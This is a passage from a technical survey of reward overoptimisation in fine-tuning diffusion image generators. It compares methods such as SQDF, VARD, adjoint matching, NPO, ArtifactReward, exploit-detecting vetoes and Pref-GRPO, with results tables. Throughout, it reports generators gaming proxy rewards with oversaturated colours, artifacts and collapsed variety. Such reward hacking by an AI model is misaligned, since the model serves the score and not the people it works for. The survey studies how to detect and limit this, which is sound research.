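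With both references, AGA reached 0.96 on GenEval and 0.97 on ImageReward in 200 steps. The original model's ImageReward was 0.92. A version that used no guidance reached 0.94 on GenEval but only 0.54 on ImageReward. This comparison favours the guided penalty, because Cao and colleagues also tested the second version without guidance, and the original model's ImageReward is −0.50 in that setting.

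On the OCR task, they tested both versions with guidance. The guided version spelt better (0.97 against 0.94) but had a lower ImageReward (0.79 against 0.83) and PickScore (22.16 against 22.23). The original model had an ImageReward of 0.92 and a PickScore of 22.45, so at the strength they used, even a frozen, guided reference did not stop the held-out scores from falling.

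## Reward gradients combined with a KL penalty

Several newer methods keep using the reward's gradient but aim for the reweighted reference distribution rather than the highest-scoring image. This distribution is the ideal model under a KL penalty, and it still contains varied images.

### Adding a penalty to an existing method

The simplest version adds a KL penalty to ordinary backpropagation. *ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) does this with a consistency model, a network that can turn an image at any noise level into a clean one in a single evaluation. Adding a little noise and denoising again improves the result. The experiments used eight steps, few enough for the gradient to pass through the whole chain. The table shows held-out scores after training on HPSv2.

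| Consistency model | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 21.18 | 0.02 |
| Policy gradient (PPO), no penalty | 21.39 | 0.51 |
| Reward gradient, no penalty | 21.29 | 0.30 |
| Reward gradient, KL penalty | 21.69 | 0.65 |

Without a KL penalty, the reward-gradient method had lower held-out scores than PPO, and with one it had higher scores. The comparison somewhat favours the penalised method because PPO had no penalty. Shekhar and Zhang also don't report the HPSv2 scores that the models reached, so readers can't tell whether the models stopped at the same training reward.

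They then varied the strength $\beta$ of the penalty. As they weakened it, people liked the images more until $\beta$ reached 0.0001, and less after that, while the reward model's predictions kept rising.

### The soft Q-function

A diffusion model with 50 steps has a long chain, and long chains caused exploding gradients and high memory use. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF), which avoids the chain by estimating how good each noisy image is. SQDF uses the usual objective, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ at every denoising step.

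In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the reward to expect after a particular action. A soft Q-function also subtracts the penalties still to come. Here the action is the choice of the next noisy image $x_{t-1}$, and under the best possible policy its value is

$$Q^*(x_t,x_{t-1})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_{t-1}\big].$$

The average is over all the finished images the pretrained model might make from $x_{t-1}$. Suppose half of them would score 6 and half 7. At $\beta=1$ the soft Q-value is 6.62, slightly above the plain average of 6.5, because the fine-tuned model can favour the higher-scoring images but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty has less weight, and the value rises to 6.93.

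Calculating this exactly would mean finishing many images from every noisy one. Earlier methods trained a network to predict the value, which is often unstable. Kang and colleagues use no extra trained network. They predict a single clean image $\hat x_0$ from the noisy one and score that:

$$Q^*(x_t,x_{t-1})\approx r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big).$$

This is a rough approximation. The standard prediction is the average of all the possible finished images, which is blurry when they differ a lot, and its score can differ from their average score. The estimate also omits $\beta$, so it is not raised for a noisy image whose finished versions could score either very high or very low. The approximation is best late in generation, when the finished image is mostly determined.

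### One round of SQDF

1. The current model generates a batch of images and stores the noisy image from every step in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws noisy images at random from the buffer, including some from earlier rounds.
3. The current model takes one denoising step from each, with fresh noise.
4. A frozen consistency model predicts the clean image, and the reward model scores it.
5. The gradient of the score passes back through the consistency model and that one denoising step. The algorithm combines it with the gradient of the KL penalty for the step and updates the weights.

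ReFL also scores a predicted image and trains a single step, but it covers only the last part of the chain and has no KL penalty. SQDF can train any step, so the quality of the prediction matters more. Early in denoising, the standard prediction often looks unlike any real image. The consistency model gives a sharper prediction. Kang and colleagues also tried running a deterministic sampler for a few steps. Two steps worked much better than the standard prediction, but four made training unstable.

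The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of early steps, where predictions are least reliable. The full loss for one step is

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward has full weight at the last of 50 steps but only 0.6% of that weight at the first. The KL penalty has the same weight at every step, so relative to the reward it is about 175 times as strong at the first step as at the last. As a result, the pretrained model probably still determines most of the picture's layout, which may explain some of the variety that SQDF preserves.

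SQDF can reuse old images without the importance weights that policy-gradient methods need. Training starts from a stored noisy image and evaluates a next step drawn by the current model. The best next step from that image is the same whichever model produced it. Reuse also keeps older, more varied images in the training data.

Kang and colleagues removed the consistency model and the buffer in turn and trained on the aesthetic score. DreamSim and LPIPS both measure variety.

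| Version | Aesthetic score | DreamSim | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the replay buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The consistency model raises the reward and lowers variety, and the buffer has the opposite effect. The versions ended at different rewards, so these figures can't show whether either component improves variety at a given reward.

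### SQDF on text-to-image models

To compare the methods in their main experiments, Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score or HPSv2, with three random seeds, and plotted held-out scores and variety against the training reward. On the aesthetic score, ReFL and DRaFT reached high rewards, but their images stopped matching the prompts and became alike. Given the same running time as SQDF, DDPO never reached a comparable reward and quickly lost variety. In the HPSv2 runs, SQDF had the best held-out scores and the most variety at equal reward.

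They repeated the aesthetic-score experiment on SDXL, a larger generator.

| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.46 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT-1 | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

On SDXL, SQDF beat DRaFT-1 on every measure in the table, despite its higher training reward. It still lost about a fifth of the original model's variety, as measured by DreamSim.

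A KL penalty might give DRaFT the same benefit, so Kang and colleagues added one to both DRaFT and DDPO and tried three strengths for each. SQDF combined reward and quality better than the penalised baselines in most cases. However, the three strengths for DRaFT covered a narrow range, from 0.03 to 0.04. The baselines also have no discount factor, so some of SQDF's lead may come from its much stronger restraint on early steps.

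Training runs for a set number of updates. An aesthetic-score run had 2,000 updates with a batch size of 64, and each update took 62 seconds on two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory, for a total of about 34 hours. The extra parts are light, since the consistency model is a LoRA addition to the same generator and the noisy images for a batch of 64 take up about 200 MB. But 34 hours is long compared with the fastest reward-gradient results.

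### Black-box rewards and a limited number of queries

Kang and colleagues also tested SQDF on a black-box reward, one that returns a score and no gradient. They used the aesthetic score as the black box and limited it to 15,360 queries over four rounds. In each round, the generator makes new images, the black box scores them, and a small network is trained to predict the scores. SQDF then trains the generator using this network's gradient. In one version, four such networks are trained on different samples of the data, and images on which their predictions disagree receive a bonus to encourage exploration.

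SEIKO, an earlier method, uses the same scheme but backpropagates the gradient through the denoising chain, with a KL penalty. The PPO version queries the black box directly. All three methods used the same number of queries, and the test prompts were for six animals absent from training.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
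| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

SQDF and SEIKO reached nearly the same reward, but SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts. This is unusually clear evidence that a method can reduce overoptimisation without using more reward queries.

This test is easier than optimising most real black-box rewards, though. The aesthetic score and its substitute were both small networks on top of CLIP, so the substitute could imitate the score almost perfectly. Human ratings would be harder to imitate. SQDF also made 20 updates per round and SEIKO made five, a difference the query count doesn't include. PPO's settings were probably poor, because its ImageReward is very low for such a modest aesthetic score.

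### VARD: learning the value of a noisy image

Value-based reinforced diffusion (VARD), by Dai and colleagues, trains the value network that SQDF avoids. The network $V_\phi(x_t,c)$ learns to predict the final reward from a noisy image, much as TDPO's critic does. But TDPO only subtracts the prediction from the reward, whereas VARD differentiates it. The generator takes one step from a noisy image, and training raises

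$$V_\phi(x_{t-1},c)-\eta\,\lVert x_{t-1}-x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$ is the pretrained model's step from the same noisy image. The squared distance serves as the KL penalty.

The final reward can be any number, even one computed by a non-differentiable function, because only the value network has to be differentiable. Dai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to make images that compress to small or large JPEG files, using an 11-million-parameter network to predict the file size. For proteins, a 42-million-parameter network predicted how much of a structure consists of helices and sheets, and the fine-tuned generator made many more sheets.

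The number of images generated during fine-tuning doesn't include those used to train the value network beforehand. For file size, the value network trained for 3,000 updates on 32 noisy images each, and the generator then trained for only 200 updates with the same batch size. For proteins, the value network learned from a database of known structures. This avoided having to generate structures to train it, but isn't possible for every task.

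Learned rewards need much less preparation. The value network is a copy of the reward model with LoRA, and eight updates were enough to prepare it. With 160,000 images, VARD reached an average HPSv2 score of 0.359 on unseen prompts, compared with 0.354 for DRaFT-LV. DDPO used 512,000 images and scored below the pretrained model in this comparison. Removing the KL penalty barely changed VARD's score, which was 0.358 without it. The penalty mattered more with other rewards, where VARD with the penalty kept the highest held-out HPSv2 scores and its images stayed closest to the pretrained model's.

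Dai and colleagues made these checks only for learned rewards. For the reward that favours small files, they note that the images became blurrier and less varied, which the reward partly encourages. For proteins, they show a wider range of structures but don't test whether real chains of amino acids would fold into them. So the evidence that VARD limits overoptimisation comes from the rewards that already had gradients.

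An image run took about half an hour on eight H800 GPUs. Training the value network alongside the generator uses more memory, and the value network's errors directly affect the generator's updates.

### Adjoint matching

Adjoint matching, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed, treats fine-tuning as a control problem. The pretrained generator moves an image from noise ($t=0$) to a finished picture ($t=1$), and training learns an extra push $u$ at each moment. The objective is to minimise

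$$\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^1\tfrac12\lVert u(X_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt-\tfrac1\beta\,r(X_1)\Big].$$

The total squared push equals the KL divergence from the pretrained process, so this is the same penalised objective. The method needs a noisy sampler that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Without one, training would not reach the reweighted distribution, because it can change the pushes but not the distribution of the starting noise.

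In each round, the algorithm generates an image in many small noisy steps and computes the reward gradient at the end. It then carries this gradient back along the stored path through the pretrained network. The result at each point, called the adjoint, shows how a change there would affect the final cost. The algorithm trains the push to match the negative of the adjoint multiplied by the noise level. Unlike DRaFT, it never differentiates through the chain of steps being trained, but the forward and backward simulations take most of the time.

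Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, trace both costs to the base process, the one that runs when there is no push. In ordinary adjoint matching it contains the pretrained network. They replace it with a linear process, $D(t)\,x$, where $D(t)$ is a known function of time. The adjoint then needs no simulation, because it is the gradient at the finished image multiplied by a known number:

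$$a(t)=\exp\Big(\int_t^1 D(\tau)\,d\tau\Big)\,\nabla g(X_1),$$

where $g$ is the cost of the finished image.

On its own, this linear process would produce only Gaussian noise. The cost therefore has to include what the pretrained model knows about real images:

$$\nabla g=\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}-\nabla\log p_{\text{ref}}-\tfrac1\beta\nabla r.$$

The second term pulls the result towards images that the pretrained model considers likely. The forward simulation also needs less computation, because a fast deterministic sampler makes the finished image in ten steps and the algorithm then adds noise to it to get the noisy images for training.

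Shin, Shin and colleagues prove that their method has the same ideal solution as ordinary adjoint matching. In practice, training may not reach that solution, because their estimate of the $p_{\text{ref}}$ term is biased and they rescale the reward differently at each noise level for stability. They also don't guarantee convergence.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. The time and memory figures cover only the two simulations or their replacements.

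| | Adjoint matching | Efficient Adjoint Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images, seconds per iteration | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| Finding the adjoint, seconds per iteration | 34.7 | 0.4 |
| Peak memory for the adjoint | 73.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Total training, GPU hours | 64 | 16 |
| PickScore | 23.00 | 23.16 |
| Held-out ImageReward | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Held-out HPSv2.1 | 0.292 | 0.297 |

The fourfold saving is in GPU hours. Cutting ordinary adjoint matching from 40 steps to ten did not help, because it learned more slowly and needed 80 GPU hours. The new method adds a constant, $C$, that affects the result considerably. PickScore was 23.16 at $C=0.51$, but 22.53 at 0.501 and 21.97 at 1.

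The held-out scores are about the same for both methods, so the redesign saves time without clearly changing overoptimisation. Both methods scored higher than the original model with guidance on ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score, but CLIP's text-matching score fell from 0.275 to 0.259 with ordinary adjoint matching and to 0.252 with the efficient version. The published comparisons do not measure variety.

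### NPO: choosing better starting noise

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces noise policy optimisation (NPO), which has the same target but uses only the reward's value. NPO trains a small network to choose the generator's starting noise and leaves the generator unchanged. It is meant for generators that make an image in one to five steps, which direct fine-tuning easily damages.

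If the sampler is deterministic, each starting noise $z$ leads to one image $g(z)$. NPO aims for the distribution

$$q^*(z)\propto\mathcal N(z;0,I)\,e^{r(g(z))/\beta}.$$

Passing noise from this distribution through the frozen generator gives exactly the reweighted reference distribution. In the bakery example, a quarter of starting noises produce correct, good photographs, and NPO learns to sample them more often.

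The network that chooses the starting noise is a small flow model. In each round, it proposes 64 starting noises, the generator turns them into images, and the reward model scores the images. The algorithm then adds noise to each proposal at three random levels and trains the network to predict high-scoring proposals better and low-scoring ones worse. This is similar to Advantage Weighted Matching. A penalty keeps the network close to one that leaves the noise distribution unchanged. No gradient passes through the generator or the reward model.

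The table shows four-step generation with SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator. The compressibility reward is the negative of the file size, so higher values mean smaller files.

| Training reward | Model | Reward | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Original | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| | NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Compressibility | Original | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
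| | Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| | NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the aesthetic score as the reward, NPO scored slightly lower than Flow-GRPO, and the held-out scores did not fall. With compressibility as the reward, NPO lost half the original variety and much of the prompt alignment. Freezing the generator therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation, because the network can still select the noises that lead to the plainest pictures.

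Shin, Yun and colleagues chose each method's settings by how steadily the training reward rose, a criterion that favours weak penalties. They therefore also varied the penalty's strength and compared the methods at the same number of reward calls. On the aesthetic score, NPO had a better combination of reward and quality than direct fine-tuning at every strength.

The protein experiment used a five-step generator and rewarded varied structures with more beta sheets. Designability is the share of structures for which a computer can find an amino-acid sequence predicted to fold into nearly the same shape. Similarity compares pairs of structures, so lower values mean more variety.

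| Model | Reward | Designability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.86 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

None of the structures from Flow-GRPO were designable. NPO reached a much higher reward and kept most of the designability on average, though the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.29, almost as large as the average. Its structures also became much more alike. NPO again did better on designability in a further comparison that used the same number of reward calls and several penalty strengths.

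NPO's extra network has 14 million parameters for images, compared with 600 million in the SANA-Sprint generator. It runs during every generation, which makes generation 2.2 to 2.6 times slower. Searching for good noise without training is slower still. On another generator, picking the best of 32 images gave an aesthetic score of 6.57 and took 2.5 seconds per image, while NPO scored 6.46 in 0.15 seconds.

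A frozen generator also limits NPO, because no choice of noise produces an image that the generator cannot make. Shin, Yun and colleagues point out that every method with this target has the same limit in theory. But direct fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so in practice it may learn to make images that the original generator could not.

### A better curve, with the same trade-off along it

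Each method has settings that make it learn faster, and these still cost quality.

| Setting | Learns faster | Keeps quality better |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor in SQDF | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Choice of stored images in SQDF | Favours high rewards and nearly clean images | Uniform |
| KL penalty in VARD | Weak | Strong |
| KL penalty in NPO | Weak | Strong |

The methods differ more than this pattern suggests. SQDF's black-box result comes closest to beating both older families at once. With the same number of reward queries, it had a higher reward and better held-out scores than PPO, and it matched SEIKO's reward with far less damage. On SDXL, SQDF also beat DRaFT on reward and quality. On similar animal prompts, SQDF had about the same ImageReward and variety as DAV, the search-based method of Lee and colleagues, and its aesthetic score was nearly a point higher.

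The case is weaker on speed. Kang and colleagues plot quality against reward, which doesn't show how quickly SQDF and DRaFT reach the same reward, and SQDF's long runs suggest that plain reward gradients are still faster when overoptimisation doesn't matter. Efficient Adjoint Matching clearly saves computation, but only compared with an older version of itself. NPO's comparisons are with policy-gradient and other black-box methods, and its aesthetic scores rose by only about 0.4.

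Much of the evidence also comes from optimising the aesthetic score on prompts made from a few dozen animal names, where overoptimisation is severe and a KL penalty can help most. None of these papers compares its method with the others at the same reward and the same number of queries. The best of these methods seem to produce higher quality than DDPO or DRaFT at a given reward, but increasing the reward further reduces that quality.

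## Reward models that are harder to exploit

Most of the methods so far take the reward model as given and change how the generator trains on it. The alternative is to improve the reward model itself, so that fast training does less harm. Kim and Sim partly do this by flattening an existing reward model without retraining it.

Collecting more human votes does not seem to be enough to make a reward model hard to exploit. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million pairwise votes, more than four times as many as HPSv3 used. When they fine-tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The same happened when they used PickScore as the reward.

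### What each kind of reward leaves out

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the damage that different rewards cause. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of denoising it. They used HPSv2 and two rewards for matching the prompt, one from the object detector Grounding DINO and one from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt.

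| Training reward | Scores that fell | Visible change |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Object accuracy and match to the prompt | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Human preference, aesthetics and DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | Smaller imbalances between scores | Still oversaturated |

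The combined reward gave steadier gains, but training still favoured improvements in HPSv2. All the models also generated malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Adding two rewards together can discourage a flaw only if at least one of them detects it. Hong and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts.

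| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did little better than chance at identifying the flawed image, and the aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image 58% of the time. Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score. In those cases, adding its score to HPSv2's does not change which image ranks higher, which helps explain why combining them did not remove the artifacts.

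### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as the fix. They ask a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes".

They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining this model. Each round, the procedure finds images that the model judges incorrectly with the current question, rewrites the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The 80% accuracy on the test pairs would be an overestimate if those pairs overlap with the images used for tuning.

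The next table shows how adding ArtifactReward to the training of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro changed its scores on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o did the scoring. T2I-R1 is an existing method that already combines four rewards. Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

| Other training rewards | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
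|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

Realism rose in every row, even for T2I-R1, so its four rewards had left room for improvement in realism. Aesthetics fell wherever HPSv2 was among the rewards, probably because the colours became less vivid.

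The untrained small model scored only 0.355 for realism, so every reward raised that score even without ArtifactReward. Overoptimisation is clearer in the 7-billion-parameter version, where training on HPSv2 lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661 and consistency to 0.426.

These results depend on one vision-language model judging images from a generator that another helped to train, and the two may miss the same flaws. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and a generator could raise its score by drawing simpler scenes, which leave less room for error.

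### Combining rewards with gates and vetoes

A reward's influence on a weighted sum depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If one reward varies by 0.3 between images and another by 0.01, equal weights give the first about 30 times as much influence. Multi-GRPO, which Liu, He and Li describe in their survey, therefore calculates a normalised advantage for each reward separately, then adds the advantages together.

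Ban and colleagues also normalise each reward separately, after finding that a plain weighted average worked poorly. They combine their preference model with two checklists of yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model answers about each image. One checks for what the prompt requests and the other for unwanted additions. A gate turns off the second checklist for prompts that leave room for invention, such as "a country road in an Impressionist style", where adding flowers is a legitimate choice.

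They also wrote detectors for exploits that they had seen in training, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Another detector compares each image with one from the original model, to catch a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon. If $z$ is the normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, training uses

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

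If an image contains an exploit, the veto lowers a preference reward of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.4 unchanged. It adds no reward for avoiding an exploit, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. But a veto works only for exploits that somebody has already noticed.

Ban and colleagues tested the result with blind votes from users of the Arena website. The Elo rating of FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202, so people should prefer the trained model over the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, gained only about 20 points, which corresponds to a 53% preference. The margins of error on three of these four ratings were 13 or 14 points.

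These ratings are much better evidence than a held-out reward, though the votes that trained the preference model came from the same website. Voters also see only one pair of images at a time, so they would not notice a loss of variety across images. The recipe also averages the weights of several separately trained models, so one cannot tell from the ratings how much the vetoes contributed.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also favours explicit rules. It reports that training on HPSv3 produced attractive, high-scoring images that broke specific requirements of the prompt.

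### Full-sized updates from near-equal scores

Even a good reward model makes small errors, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify them.

Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$ within the group. The error then accounts for a share

$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

of the variance in the advantages. With $e=0.01$, this is 1% when $s=0.1$ and 50% when $s=0.01$. As the generator's images for a prompt become more alike, $s$ falls, and the division scales up a signal that is increasingly made of error. Random errors would largely cancel over many prompts. A consistent one, such as a slight preference for dark images, pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

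In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in GRPO. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward, its images became unnaturally dark as the score rose.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. In the OCR runs that He and colleagues made without a KL penalty, this lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. It prevented about 13% of the fall in HPSv3 (raising the score from 8.11 to 8.32), about 40% of the fall in PickScore and half of the fall in the aesthetic score. The division evidently contributes to overoptimisation, but most of the damage to HPSv3 had other causes.

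Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1(x_i\succ x_j).$$

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that small errors no longer receive disproportionate weight because win rates spread out between 0 and 1. But their method still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the winner gets an advantage of 1.53, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers, since without them a single unusual score among eight can produce an advantage of 2.65.

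The next table compares versions of FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench and T2I-CompBench both measure how well images follow their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | Held-out PickScore | Held-out ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
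| Pref-GRPO's win rates | 69.46 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO did best throughout, but its judge is a different model from those in the other rows, so the gain may come from a better judge rather than from using win rates. Turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates would separate the two explanations. In the HPSv2 row, both held-out rewards rose even though the images were oversaturated and followed their prompts less well, so held-out rewards can miss these faults.

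### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame reward hacking partly on using the same reward target for all prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, yet many methods minimise $C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$ with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. The value of $C$ does not affect training, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Their concern still makes sense, because this loss keeps pushing the generator towards higher rewards after it has reached the best score that a good image can earn for a prompt.

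Their method uses the generator's own images to set targets. Before training, it generates 50 images per prompt and scores each one with several rewards. It keeps the images on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. If three images score (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4) on two rewards, the frontier contains the first two.

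During training, optimal transport pairs weaker images with frontier points to minimise the total squared distance between their scores. The method reduces that distance by passing reward gradients through the last two denoising steps. It also uses a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse. When there are such signs, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. A later stage uses only the remaining rewards, with better images from the current model as targets.

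Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards. The joint domination rate is the share of images that score higher than the original model's on all four rewards, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on all four. If the rewards were independent and training had no effect, both rates would be about 6%.

| Training method | Joint domination | Joint collapse |
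|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP, a preference model, alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted mix of the four rewards | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score for 88% of images but raised all four reward scores for only 8%, which an average would not have shown. The Pareto method did better, but it still raised all four for only one image in six.

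Much of its benefit seems to come from dropping weak rewards. Joint domination was 7.4% with the precomputed frontiers alone and 14.9% when the vision-language model could also remove rewards. Ten annotators preferred the full method to the original model 76% of the time and to the best weighted mix 80% of the time, but to HP alone only 61% of the time. A single accurate reward may therefore work better than a mixture that includes poor ones.

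### When overoptimisation begins

The choice of reward also affects how long training can safely continue. In their imitation experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Tighkhorshid and colleagues tried some rewards that compared the fast and slow generators' images using an encoder such as CLIP, which summarises an image as a list of features. Other rewards compared the pixels directly or measured the divergence between the models.

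Every encoder-based reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17 of 20, after which quality stopped improving. The pixel and divergence rewards rose more slowly and were still rising at the end. Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the difference to image changes that an encoder cannot detect. A 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, so an encoder with 1,000 features misses almost all directions of small change, while pixel comparison misses far fewer.

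On this account, rewards that take longer to exploit are also slower to learn from. With the same training budget, the pixel reward gave a worse FID (29.8) than CLIP (27.4). But the runs ended before the pixel reward had peaked, so the claim that it takes longer to exploit is partly a prediction. The timing also depends on image size, as the encoder-based rewards stayed useful for longer on 64×64 images.

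Using several encoders should leave fewer changes undetected, since all of them would have to miss a change. Four encoders together gave an FID of 26.4, but the improvement over CLIP was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. On the smaller images, adding one particular encoder to CLIP made the result worse.

### What the fixes cost

Most of these changes require more computation for each generated image.

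| Change to the reward | Additional work |
|---|---|
| No division by the standard deviation | None |
| ArtifactReward | One query per image to a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Checklists and vetoes | About 18 questions per image on average for the first checklist, plus the second checklist and the detectors |
| Pref-GRPO | 28 comparisons for eight images, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, instead of eight scores |
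| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 50 images per prompt before training, each scored by every reward |

The number of comparisons in Pref-GRPO grows with the square of the group size, so the groups of 24 in *Flow-GRPO* would need at least 276 per prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues used groups of eight and trained on 64 H20 GPUs, with the judge running on an inference server. According to He and colleagues, the method takes too much computation and works only with preference-based rewards. Ba and colleagues took two hours to prepare their Pareto frontiers, about 12% of training time, and report that training then converged five times faster.

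Mixing rewards can also slow learning per image. This happened when He and colleagues added the aesthetic score and ImageReward to the OCR reward in a run without a KL penalty. They weighted OCR at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each, but the extra rewards probably had more influence than their weights alone would give them, because OCR scores lie between 0 and 1 while ImageReward has a wider range. If ImageReward varied eight times as much as the OCR score within a group, the two would have had equal influence. Normalising each reward separately might therefore have reduced the slowdown. The published learning curves for the mixture show only the OCR score, so it is unknown whether the slower run produced better pictures.

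## The same trade-off in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. A small change to the model's weights either leaves the chosen tokens unchanged or replaces some of them, so the text's score changes in jumps. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for a count of detected giraffes, and we cannot simply backpropagate a reward gradient through the sampler.

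In one respect text is easier than images. The probability of a whole text $y$ for a prompt $x$ is an exact product of token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO don't need a special sampler for language models. Without reward gradients, the main choice is whether to generate new texts throughout training or learn from stored comparisons. Learning from stored comparisons takes much less compute.

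### The overoptimisation curves

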